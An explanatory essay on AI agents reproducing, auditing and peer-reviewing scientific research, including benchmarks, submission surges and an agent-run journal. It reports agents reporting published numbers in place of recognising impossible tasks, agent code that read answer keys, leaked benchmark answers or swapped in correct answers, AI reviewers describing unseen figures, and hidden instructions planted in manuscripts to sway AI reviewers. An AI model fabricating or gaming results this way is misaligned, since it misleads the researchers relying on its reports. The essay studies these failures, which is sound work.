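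The two studies mostly measure different abilities. The social science agents had a script that already did the analysis, while those in *PaperBenchX* had to build the experiment from a description that left choices open. Apart from ten tasks they knew to be impossible, Alizadeh and colleagues also kept only papers whose code worked and results that were identical when people ran the code three times. Matching one number is also easier than meeting dozens of criteria. The lower scores on *PaperBenchX* aren't due to weaker models, since its leading agents used newer ones. The subject does matter, however, as agents on *PaperBenchX* averaged 84% in computational materials science and 34% on radio-frequency filters and similar surfaces.

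The 93.4% is one agent's success rate on results already known to be reproducible, so it doesn't measure how much of social science would hold up when checked. A large project by human researchers gives a better idea. Brodeur (2026) reports that more than 85% of the published claims it examined were computationally reproducible. When the researchers varied the analysis in reasonable ways, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. An agent that only reruns the original script would not detect that the other 28% are fragile.

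Progress has been quick, though earlier tests were also harder. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), agents had to rate how well the main findings of 112 social science papers reproduced, and some of the papers had real faults. The best agent gave the correct rating for 36.6% of them, on what *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes as a scale from 1 to 4.

When asked to reproduce a paper's results, agents may recall or infer some of the answers instead of computing them. Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex on the social science part of CORE-Bench, an older test. Both agents scored 100% when they could see the papers' titles and authors, but with these hidden, Claude Code fell to 88.9% and Codex to 76.5%.

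Ten of the tasks were impossible because necessary data or code was missing, and the right response was to say so. Without the paper, both agents did this in all 30 attempts. With the paper, Claude Code recognised that the task was impossible in only 19 of 30 attempts, and Codex in 27. In the other attempts, they tended to report the paper's number.

Alizadeh and colleagues then added an instruction to prefer analyses that "most closely align" with the paper. Claude Code recognised 21 of 30 impossible tasks and Codex 18. Alizadeh and colleagues present this as evidence that a leading prompt makes agents fabricate results. Codex's result fits that claim, but Claude Code did slightly better than it had with the paper alone, so most of the harm to its performance came from seeing the published results. A journal could avoid much of this harm by withholding those results until the agent has reported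 its own.

### An audit that others can't rerun

Once reproduction takes little effort, anyone can check thousands of papers. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated check on 4,452 sets of data and code from five economics journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. This is 78% of the articles, much worse than Brodeur's figure, but it counts articles with at least one discrepancy, whereas Brodeur's counts individual claims. If 15% of claims fail and each article contains ten independent claims, about 80% of articles will have at least one failure. Schwartz and colleagues have published their workflow, so an economist who doubts a flagged discrepancy can rerun the check.

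Nobody can reproduce the most contentious audit of the autumn, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, an anonymous website about two economists known for their work on inequality and on taxing the rich. The economist Tyler Cowen brought it to wide attention on 28 October 2026 in a blog post with the same title. The site reports 2,035 problems in 138 papers. It classes 147 of them as serious enough to change a headline number, and reports that 69% of the papers have at least one. Of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction, 97% made the paper's claim look stronger than it was.

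According to the site, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra audited each paper separately, recomputing its main numbers where they could. A third agent then tried to refute every finding, discarded those it refuted and graded the rest. But the auditor released neither the code nor the data behind these checks (Kelkar, 2026, *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*). Outsiders therefore can't tell how many findings the third agent rejected or whether the calculations were right.

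Readers can still check some findings by comparing a paper with the study it cites. One such finding concerns a proposed British tax that would top up what the very rich pay to 2% of their wealth each year. According to the audit, the paper assumes that everyone worth over £100 million now pays 0.2%, while the study it cites uses 1.2% for those worth between £100 million and £1 billion. With the cited figures, the tax would raise about £8 billion instead of £10 billion.

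Other findings are disagreements about method. One is that a paper treats shareholders as paying all of the corporate tax, whereas government agencies assign part of it to workers and other investors. This choice affects the result, but it isn't a mistake like a wrong figure. The audit also lists as a problem that it "could not rebuild the paper's numbers" from public files. Agents often fail at reproduction, so the problem could lie with the paper or with the agents.

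According to Kelkar, Zucman called the episode, and especially Cowen's part in it, a hit job. He replied that other researchers had scrutinised the work for years and added, "Our code and data are public." That is a fair contrast with the audit, and the public code and data also made the audit possible. But his reply doesn't address the particular findings, and years of scrutiny can miss errors.

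The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., whom Kelkar quotes, welcomes easy checking but thinks that replications must themselves be replicable, and that the missing material "is enough to ignore the exercise". When Pielke used Claude to update an analysis from his own 1999 paper, he found that parts of the work still needed expert judgement. Kelkar, a colleague of Saez and Zucman at Berkeley, is more pessimistic and expects hostile audits to produce an endless exchange of papers and replications. Ignoring the whole audit seems too strong, because methodologists can verify a finding such as the British tax estimate from published sources, but the audit's totals deserve little weight without the working behind them.

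No independent check of the full audit seems to have appeared by early December. A rough comparison comes from *The Economist* and the research-checking firm Refine, which examined 100 randomly chosen papers accepted by the top five economics journals and found at least one grave error in one in ten (quoted in Cowen, 2026, *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*). The audit's 69% could mean that Saez and Zucman's work is unusually weak, that the auditor used a looser definition of "serious", or that many findings are false alarms. The Refine exercise included a human check for serious errors, but the audit's description doesn't mention one.

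A similar audit, which used Claude Opus 5.5, listed 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers, and specialists have looked at a few of them. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that experts quickly recognised many of them as the AI's own errors. The first on the list faulted a paper for saying that its simulations matched observations. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. Torrey examined only a few findings, on papers he already knew, so his checks can't establish the audit's false-alarm rate.

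## Does rising output make new ways of checking necessary?

Specialists have examined only a few of the alleged errors in astrophysics, and referees have a similar backlog of unpublished papers to review. The builders of Bohrium and SciMaster cite the strain on referees as one reason science needs agent-run workflows with shared records. Submission counts confirm the strain, at least in machine learning, but they are much weaker evidence that agents should run more of the research.

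### Submissions and reviewers

ICLR, the conference whose workshop accepted a paper by The AI Scientist, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, according to *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026). It had received 11,672 the year before, according to *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum post by root. A social media post by Hiemstra (2026) puts the 2027 figure at 60,000. That count is unofficial, but the post includes a screenshot in which another researcher, Denny Zhou, says that ICLR 2027 received more submissions than all the earlier conferences combined. The earlier conferences apparently received about 56,000 in total.

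Submissions to NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, more than doubled in five years (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). Submissions to the AI conference AAAI doubled in one year (Verma, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, 2026). The table also includes figures for ICML (Dudík, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026) and for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, from its public list. The last row covers arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026).

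| Venue | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 11,672 (2025), 19,525 (2026) | About 60,000 (2027, unofficial) | 18,054 (2026) |
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 21,921 (2025) |
| ICML | – | Over 24,000 (2026) | About 17,000 (2026) |
| AAAI | About half as many (2025) | Nearly 29,000 (2026) | 28,000 committee members (2026) |
| STOC | About 800 (2025 and 2026, each) | 1,665 (2027) | – |
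| arXiv, one month | 9,869 (September 2016), 20,569 (September 2024) | 40,363 (September 2026) | Volunteer moderators |

At three reviews a paper, STOC needs about 5,000 reviews for 2027 instead of 2,400. ICLR's reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews in 2026, about 3.9 per submission and 4.2 per reviewer. At the same rates, 60,000 submissions would require about 234,000 reviews from 55,000 people.

Conferences have so far found enough reviewers. AAAI tripled its committee while its submissions doubled, and NeurIPS had slightly more reviewers than papers. Finding enough experts is harder. ICLR's programme chairs explain in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* that newcomers to a fast-growing field may not recognise common mistakes in experimental design. About 20% of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review.

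ICLR now requires authors to supply reviews. 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), a Chinese news report on the conference's first reviews, describes the rules. Each submission must have a qualified author who promises to review at least three papers, unless none of its authors qualifies. Anyone named on three or more submissions must review at least six. If a share u of submissions has no qualified author, and each of the others brings c reviews, authors supply

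(1 − u) × c

reviews per submission. With u at 0.2 and c at 3, this is 2.4, well below the 3.9 of 2026. An author named on ten submissions who reviews only six papers contributes 0.6 of a review for each. The conference therefore still depends on people who review more than the minimum.

Evidence from outside computing is weaker. The International Communication Association (ICA) reports 13,677 submissions to its 2027 conference, but its statistics sheet lists the same number of unique authors, so one of the figures may be wrong. According to the technology reporter 闻 (2026), submissions to the AI category on arXiv, which also covers physics and mathematics, grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while submissions to the other categories roughly doubled. Those other categories include much of computer science, so their growth doesn't show that chemistry or history journals face a comparable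 surge.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

arXiv was growing long before anyone could write a paper with AI. Between September 2016 and September 2024, its monthly submissions rose by an average of 9.6% a year. Two more years at that rate would have brought them to about 24,700, but the actual figure was 40,363. About 79% of the increase since 2024 is therefore growth beyond the earlier trend.

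AI tools probably account for much of this excess. Boboris, writing for arXiv, says they are helping to drive the increase, and reports that submissions per author are rising sharply across open repositories, as one would expect if each author were writing faster. But the excess doesn't measure the effect of AI tools alone, because AI's success has also drawn more people to study it. ICLR's chairs say that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools could contribute substantially.

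The most direct evidence on individual authors is still *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, which linked the adoption of language models to gains in output of up to 89.3%. The researchers inferred adoption from the wording of the text, so they may have missed people who carefully edited what the models wrote. Scientists also chose when to adopt, and someone with several papers to write has more reason to try a drafting tool, so some of the apparent gain may reflect work already under way.

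Even if every arXiv author had adopted a model and gained the full 89.3%, submissions would have grown by a factor of 1.89, slightly less than they actually grew in two years. Newer tools that do more than help with drafting, or a larger number of authors, must account for some of the rise. The same study concluded that complex language had become an unreliable sign of a paper's merit. Editors who treated good prose as a sign of care have therefore lost a quick way to sort submissions just as the number has grown.

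Cheaper writing also changes which papers are worth submitting. An author gains by submitting a paper when

p × V > C

where p is the chance of acceptance, V is what acceptance is worth to the author, and C is the cost of producing the paper. If AI cuts C to a tenth, a paper with a tenth of the chance becomes worth submitting. The average quality of submissions can then fall even if AI makes no individual paper worse. V matters too, and it has little to do with AI. 侯 (2026), in *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生*, describes a "slow research" appeal in China that asked academics not to judge applicants for graduate study by how many papers they had published.

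Submission counts also overstate the amount of new research. Authors can split one study into several "salami" papers, which arXiv complains about, and they can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. ICLR rejected 8,408 papers in 2026, and authors withdrew another 5,042, so many of these may be counted again at other conferences. ICLR accepted 27.4% of its submissions. If every paper had that chance each time and its authors resubmitted until it was accepted, it would need 3.6 submissions on average and, at ICLR's number of reviews per submission, about 14 reviews. Poor reviews add to the load when they cause good papers to be rejected and resubmitted.

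Some papers contain signs that nobody read them closely before submission. The Next Web reports a study in which one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate rose tenfold but is still below 0.4% of papers. It measures carelessness more than AI use, because an author who checks the references will remove the false ones. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists ICLR 2027 submissions and arXiv papers that describe their own results as placeholders or leave blanks where results should be. One includes the statement "all values are simulated placeholder results". Shah notes that such statements don't establish whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to deceive.

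### From more papers to more agents

If submissions keep rising, science will need fewer of them, more referees or cheaper ways to check them. Execution traces could make checking cheaper, but their effect on the queue is limited. ICLR's chairs distinguish a paper's correctness, or whether convincing evidence supports its claims, from its significance, or whether the finding is new and important. A trace helps mainly with correctness. If referees spend a fraction f of their time on correctness and software takes over all of that work, the same referees can handle

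1 / (1 − f)

times as many papers. If f is a half, they can handle twice as many, but submissions to ICLR apparently tripled in a single year. Many referees also don't have time to rerun an analysis now. For them, a trace would make reviews better without making them faster.

Referees would not need traces to catch the crudest faults. They can detect an invented reference by looking it up and reject a paper with placeholder results after reading its tables. Traces are more useful for finding hidden faults, such as the use of test data in training, which Luo and colleagues' reviewing model could seldom identify from the paper alone.

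None of this shows that agents should do more of the research. A defender of agents can reply that their papers are easier to check, because an agent's run can carry a record that most ordinary papers lack. Whether this reduces the load depends on how many papers the agents produce. Suppose that an ordinary paper takes ten hours to check and one with a good trace takes four. If traced agent runs replace 50 of a field's 100 ordinary papers, the load falls from 1,000 hours to 700. If the field keeps all 100 and agents add 200 more, the load rises to 1,800. Replacing one ordinary paper with m traced ones saves time only if

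m < v₀ / v₁

where v₀ and v₁ are the times needed to check an ordinary paper and a traced one. In this example the limit is 2.5. Bohrium's builders say that their agents cut some tasks from months to days. If scientists used even a small part of that time to write more papers, they would soon exceed the limit.

The builders also argue that long pipelines are hard to manage by hand. This supports automation, but automation doesn't always require a language model. A laboratory that puts every sample through the same 20 steps can write a script that runs them the same way each time and can log each run. Mo points out that tools such as MLflow and Weights & Biases already record the settings and results of machine-learning experiments automatically. They can do this whether a person or an agent runs the experiment. Agents are more useful where the next step depends on the last result, or where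 nobody can predict what will go wrong.

Mo adds that these tools work better for engineering than for scientific checking, and that a biology laboratory's workflow doesn't connect to a physics laboratory's. That supports the call for shared formats.

### Caps, names and videos

Venues have mostly responded by making it harder to submit. arXiv has tightened its rules several times. Since autumn 2025, it has required proof of acceptance elsewhere for review articles in computer science, because many were little more than an "annotated bibliography", The Decoder reports. On 21 January 2026, it began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

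arXiv has also set a penalty for authors who leave "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output, such as invented references or a note to replace illustrative data with real numbers. 404 Media reports that they face a one-year ban, after which arXiv will take their papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Critics quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* doubt that arXiv can enforce the rule. Authors can also avoid the penalty by deleting the evidence before they submit.

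Since 1 October 2026, each person has been able to submit only two papers a month to arXiv, and rejected papers count towards the limit because they also use moderators' time. In October, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month isn't enough to show what would have happened without the cap. But co-authors can get around it by taking turns to submit, because the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, as the blogger telescoper (2026) notes.

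Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of the cap. AI tools and automated laboratories let a scientist get from one question to the next in days instead of months, but under the cap, the volunteers' time determines how much of that work enters the record. This disadvantages productive scientists whose results are sound. Without a cap, though, the same volunteers would have to examine everything, and other authors would wait longer. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures.

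ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions for 2027 and authors without a qualified reviewer to one. If anyone exceeds a limit, ICLR says it will reject excess papers at random until every author is within it. The 20-paper limit affects few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. The other limit is aimed at a group whose papers did worse. In 2026, ICLR rejected a quarter of the papers without a qualified reviewer before review, and accepted those it did review at about half the usual rate. (A quarter would be nearly 1,000 papers, more than the 779 early rejections that ICLR reports for the whole conference, so its two accounts evidently count differently.)

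About 40% of the papers without a qualified reviewer, or roughly 8% of all submissions, came from authors who had submitted several such papers. The new limits would therefore have removed only a small part of the 2026 total, and they did not prevent the apparent threefold rise. The chairs also acknowledge that the one-paper limit gives qualified researchers a reason to offer "gift authorships" on work they did not do.

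STOC's approach is more demanding. Its committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The conference publishes the submitted papers with their authors' names. For each paper, an author must therefore spend time that an AI tool can't easily save and be willing to answer for the work in public. Submissions still doubled. The rules may have prevented a larger rise or improved the papers, but the submission count can't show either.

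A submission fee would also raise the cost C of a weak paper, though it would matter most to authors without grants. Funders face a similar problem: according to Google DeepMind, researchers already hand grant proposals over to agents. An interview would test whether applicants understand their own proposals, much as STOC's video does, but it would take up the panel's time.

Detecting bad submissions takes human time too. For ICLR 2026, software compared each paper's references with bibliographic databases, but it wrongly flagged many references, such as those whose titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore examined each flagged paper, and ICLR rejected those with confirmed fabrications.

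Another approach is to help authors find mistakes before they submit. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that gives authors private feedback. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said it had led them to run new experiments. These figures come only from authors who chose to respond, and Google staff helped write the announcement. If the reports are accurate, the tool helps authors fix some errors before referees see them, but it doesn't reduce the number of papers referees have to read.

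### Requiring the trace itself

None of these rules requires authors to submit an execution trace, and Mo, who wants traces to become standard, says that no major journal requires them. The closest equivalent is an ICLR 2027 rule for reviewers. Those who use a language model for any part of a review must submit their own original assessment and the full exchange with the model, according to 机器之心, which mentions no such requirement for authors.

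A rule for authors would also need enforcement. In Dudík's survey of ICML reviewers, 22.5% of those forbidden to use a language model said they had used one anyway. Authors might likewise leave out failed runs, or submit a tidy record that an agent wrote afterwards. A venue could trust a trace more if the platform that ran the work logged it automatically and sent it directly to the venue, which is an argument for the kind of infrastructure that Bohrium's builders propose.

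If 60,000 submissions to ICLR each included as much code as an average Kosmos run executes (42,000 lines), the conference would receive about 2.5 billion lines, and software would have to do most of the checking.

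## Can agents review scientific papers reliably?

An AI reviewer can read only the manuscript, or it can also inspect the code and rerun the analysis. A text-only reviewer may notice that the abstract and a table give different accuracies, but it can't tell whether a script copied the correct answers from a file, because the paper would read the same either way. The broadest trial so far of agents as scientists included both kinds of review, and the difference between them was large.

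### 936 agents in 35 laboratories

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, describes twelve weeks in which 936 agents did research on a server built for them. alphaXiv, a company that runs a platform for discussing papers, led the study and posted the preprint on 19 November 2026. The trial grew from one laboratory to five and then 35 (Maier, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 2026). People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

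The agents wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. Each study came with runnable code, raw data and a record linking every number to the result behind it, as בליזובסקי reports in *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים* (2026). Most experiments trained or examined fairly small open language models. Maier describes the public archive as holding the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs, but doesn't list full execution traces. If the archive lacks them, an outsider can rerun a study but can't count the versions an agent tried and dropped before reporting one.

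The agents developed some good habits that no one had imposed. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected their own claims before publishing. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Agents also audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved output files, and reproduced every claim they tested. The tested numbers therefore matched the outputs, but this kind of audit can't detect whether the original measurement was bad.

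The agents were much worse at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. Suppose a new training method raises accuracy by an estimated 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 11. The result isn't statistically significant, but it is compatible with a gain of 11 points as well as with none, so the experiment was too small to tell whether the method helps. Rerunning the script would return the same interval and wouldn't reveal the mistake. Human authors often make this mistake too, so the 68% doesn't show that agents are worse than humans. The agents also made a cruder mistake when they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors (a server's refusals of too many requests) as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

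### The agents' own journal

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, which had an agent as its editor. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or less than four cents each. When the referee panel stopped during a credit outage, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
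- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script put the correct answer in place of any failed attempt.

The editor issued a warning, and within two minutes another agent found leaked benchmark answers in its own submission and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

The journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly disclosed the limitation. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". An objection from them multiplies the odds that a paper is broken by

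P(objection | broken) / P(objection | corrected) = (11/16) / (10/16) = 1.1

If half of all papers are broken, an objection raises the probability that a particular paper is broken from 50% to about 52%. Sixteen pairs is a small sample, but a useful referee should object to broken papers much more often than to sound ones.

Even a referee that judges papers poorly can apparently be a good source of things to test. Referees' criticisms became much more informative once a guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran these on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the headline conclusion, and so did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Believing every major criticism would have been wrong about half the time, and ignoring the minor ones would have missed some fatal faults. These figures don't show how many of the studies were wrong, because several criticisms may concern the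 same paper. The testing scripts can also contain mistakes.

### More rigour, fewer new ideas

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that research by a group of AI agents was more rigorous than human work but much less novel. The claim about rigour comes from a blinded comparison in which two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and matched human preprints from the same months.

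| Quality, rated out of 10 | Agents' average minus humans' average |
|---|---|
| Claims in proportion to the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed for reproduction | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. So the comparison is better evidence for that laboratory's process than for agents in general.

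The raters were also text-only models, and all 21 hosted text-only judging set-ups in the study failed a simple check against text with scrambled words. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that AI judges also agree only weakly with scientists about research ideas. A small model trained on scientists' own ratings did up to 27% better, so the weakness may be fixable. Human experts could see the small gap in novelty quite differently.

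The gap is much larger when measured by what the papers contributed. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks without losing old skills. Of their 125 core studies on it, 20% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. 11% of the agents' studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of the human papers. But the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour new methods, while the agents' studies had not been through any such selection, so the gap between agents and the average human researcher is probably smaller.

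### AI reviewers at conferences

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, used AI agents as lead authors and first reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. The average score was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the average correlation between two models' scores was 0.48. A paper's score could therefore depend heavily on which model reviewed it.

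The 79 papers that the AI reviewers scored at least 4 on average went to human experts, who had not seen the AI reviews. GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that the authors had shown only their positive results. The organisers accepted 48 papers. No expert reviewed the 174 papers that averaged below 4, so the conference's results don't show how many good papers the models rejected. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed some of the leading papers, found them technically correct but "neither interesting nor important", according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*.

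AAAI ran a far larger trial on ordinary submissions to its 2026 conference. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one review labelled as AI-generated, at a cost of less than $1 per paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. It could write and run short programs to test a formula, but it received only the PDF, so it could not rerun the paper's analysis.

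In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. They rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at spotting technical errors, but more likely to dwell on minor issues. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers. Their system caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It caught 76.4% of correctness errors but only 44.8% of errors about a paper's significance. These figures leave out false alarms, and the agents' journal shows that this can be a large omission.

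In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four language models review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. Depending on the model, between 17.5% and 100% of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection. After Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Published articles can deserve major revision, so some of the harsh verdicts may have been right. But if a model gives every paper the same verdict, an editor can't use it to distinguish strong papers from weak ones. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), other AI reviewers instead gave inflated scores, missed errors and described figures that they had not received.

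### How consistent and useful human reviews are

An AI reviewer that disagrees with a human committee isn't necessarily wrong, because human committees often disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% and 50.6%). A committee that accepted a quarter of papers at random would have rejected three quarters of the other's choices, so the human committees did better than chance.

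Kim and colleagues therefore asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers could run commands and open the code, which was available for 74% of the papers. One AI reviewer confirmed a weakness in a paper's equation solver by making it crash on a difficult input.

The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. But a smaller share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct (86.2%, compared with 92.3% for the best human). The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine. Kim and colleagues say this limit held AI to a stricter standard, but it may have helped the models by making them leave out their weaker points. The best human reviewers received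 about twice as many fully positive ratings in total as GPT-5.2 (544 against 259).

A later comparison, King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), favours AI more strongly. They found AI reviews better on every measure they could construct, even against reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They also cite two journal comparisons that conflict. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, while two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria without knowing which reviews were AI-written. Someone still needs to look at the code, because a review can be thorough and helpful to the author and still miss a leaked answer key.

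Tools seem to help AI reviewers most when they can directly check a possible error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in recent preprints. On astrophysics papers, the coding agent Claude Code caught more mathematical and numerical errors than a single call to a Claude model. A system that had to retrieve every cited paper was by far the best at finding false citations, but it had no clear lead on machine-learning papers, apparently because the models had already learned that literature.

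No such tool exists for judging importance. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that GPT-4o's ratings of finance papers predicted which ones leading journals would publish, but only its ratings of correctness and exposition contributed to the prediction, not those of originality and significance. GPT-4o is old, but authors and reviewers at AAAI complained of the same weakness in a newer system.

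### Shared blind spots and hidden instructions

Journals use several referees partly because one may notice what another misses. Copies of similar models offer less of this protection. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 21% of the pairs compared, while two human reviewers did so in only 3%. Suppose that a share b of flaws is invisible to every model on a panel, and that each model has an independent chance d of catching any other flaw. A panel of k models then misses a share

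b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ᵏ

of all flaws. If b is 0.3 and d is 0.6, one model misses 58% of flaws and three miss 34%, but even a hundred would miss 30%. Adding a person or a program that reruns the analysis can reduce b, which more copies can't do.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) likewise warns that agents can "reproduce shared systematic errors" and introduces MoltJournal, another journal for agents. Torres notes in *No. 036* (2026) that MoltJournal draws its reviewers from different model families where possible and records every review and decision in a public log. Different families may still share training data and habits, so mixing them will reduce shared errors but not eliminate them.

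Authors can also try to manipulate AI reviewers by hiding instructions in a manuscript. Torres describes a Retraction Watch report that researcher Nick Brown found such text in the figures of published papers. Agents4Science scanned its submissions and caught two attempts, but it may have missed others. A reviewer that reads a paper's code and data can encounter hidden instructions there too, so the result of rerunning the analysis is safer evidence than the reviewer's opinion of that result.

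### Bans and supervised use

Some computer science conferences ban reviewers from using language models, while others allow them for polishing prose or explaining background. ICML compared two such rules in a randomised trial in 2026. One banned all use, and the other let reviewers use models to understand papers and polish their own text but not to judge the work. The choice of rule made almost no difference to decisions. Dudík reports that 27.0% of papers moved at random to the ban were accepted, compared with 26.5% of the rest.

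But the trial compared rules on AI use, and many reviewers ignored them. Among reviewers assigned at random, detection software classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the looser rule. This software often misclassifies polished human text as AI-written, so the true shares are uncertain. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if models judged the papers.

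Supporters of a ban can point out that 36.5% of reviewers under the looser rule admitted to a use it forbade. If reviewers may ask a model to explain a paper, it is hard to stop them from asking what is wrong with it. Submissions are also confidential, and some AI services keep what users upload. Respondents to the AAAI survey feared that reviewers would lose their skills and that authors would tailor their papers to the AI. Verma adds that early-career researchers, who do much of the reviewing, are already overburdened and so have good reason to hand the work to AI. If many of them hand it to the same few models, a field could have far fewer independent opinions than reviewers.

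Bans on using AI models in peer review are hard to enforce, however. ICML marked papers so that a review would contain traces if a model had read the file. It found 398 violators among reviewers who were also authors and rejected 497 of their submissions. The marks flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, but 22.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted breaking it. A ban may therefore lead many reviewers to hide their use of models from editors.

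The case for supervised use is that AI can do the tedious checking while people make the decisions. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that runs a paper's code to test its claims and gives reviewers the evidence without a verdict. With its reports, reviewers spent 74.1% less time on each paper and found an average of 9.4 issues instead of 5.6. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that the conference run the code and generate the account that reviewers read, so that authors can't hide a limitation by rewording it. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI reviews can improve papers but thinks that publication decisions still need an accountable editor. Dividing the work this way fits the evidence better than a ban or full automation, because the models are strongest at finding technical errors and weakest at judging what matters. It depends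 on editors having the time and confidence to overrule the AI.

### Who checks the checker?

Mo calls using AI to verify AI a "recursive trust problem" because each check needs another until a person judges the result. Mo adds that some failures, such as a subtle trick to earn a high score, may escape every AI checker.

This objection is weaker when a checker reports a fault that others can test. For example, if an agent says that leaked answers inflated a score, someone can remove those answers and rerun the experiment without having to trust the agent's honesty or skill.

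A reliable test of a paper's claim has to be simple enough for a person to understand, and it has to use code and data that the agent under review can't alter. People also need to agree on what result would refute the claim, preferably before they run the test. Even when a proof is machine-checked, a person still has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper, because the proof checker verifies only the formal statement. Torres describes an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication whose machine-checked proof covers calculations without division, while the theorem in the paper allows division.

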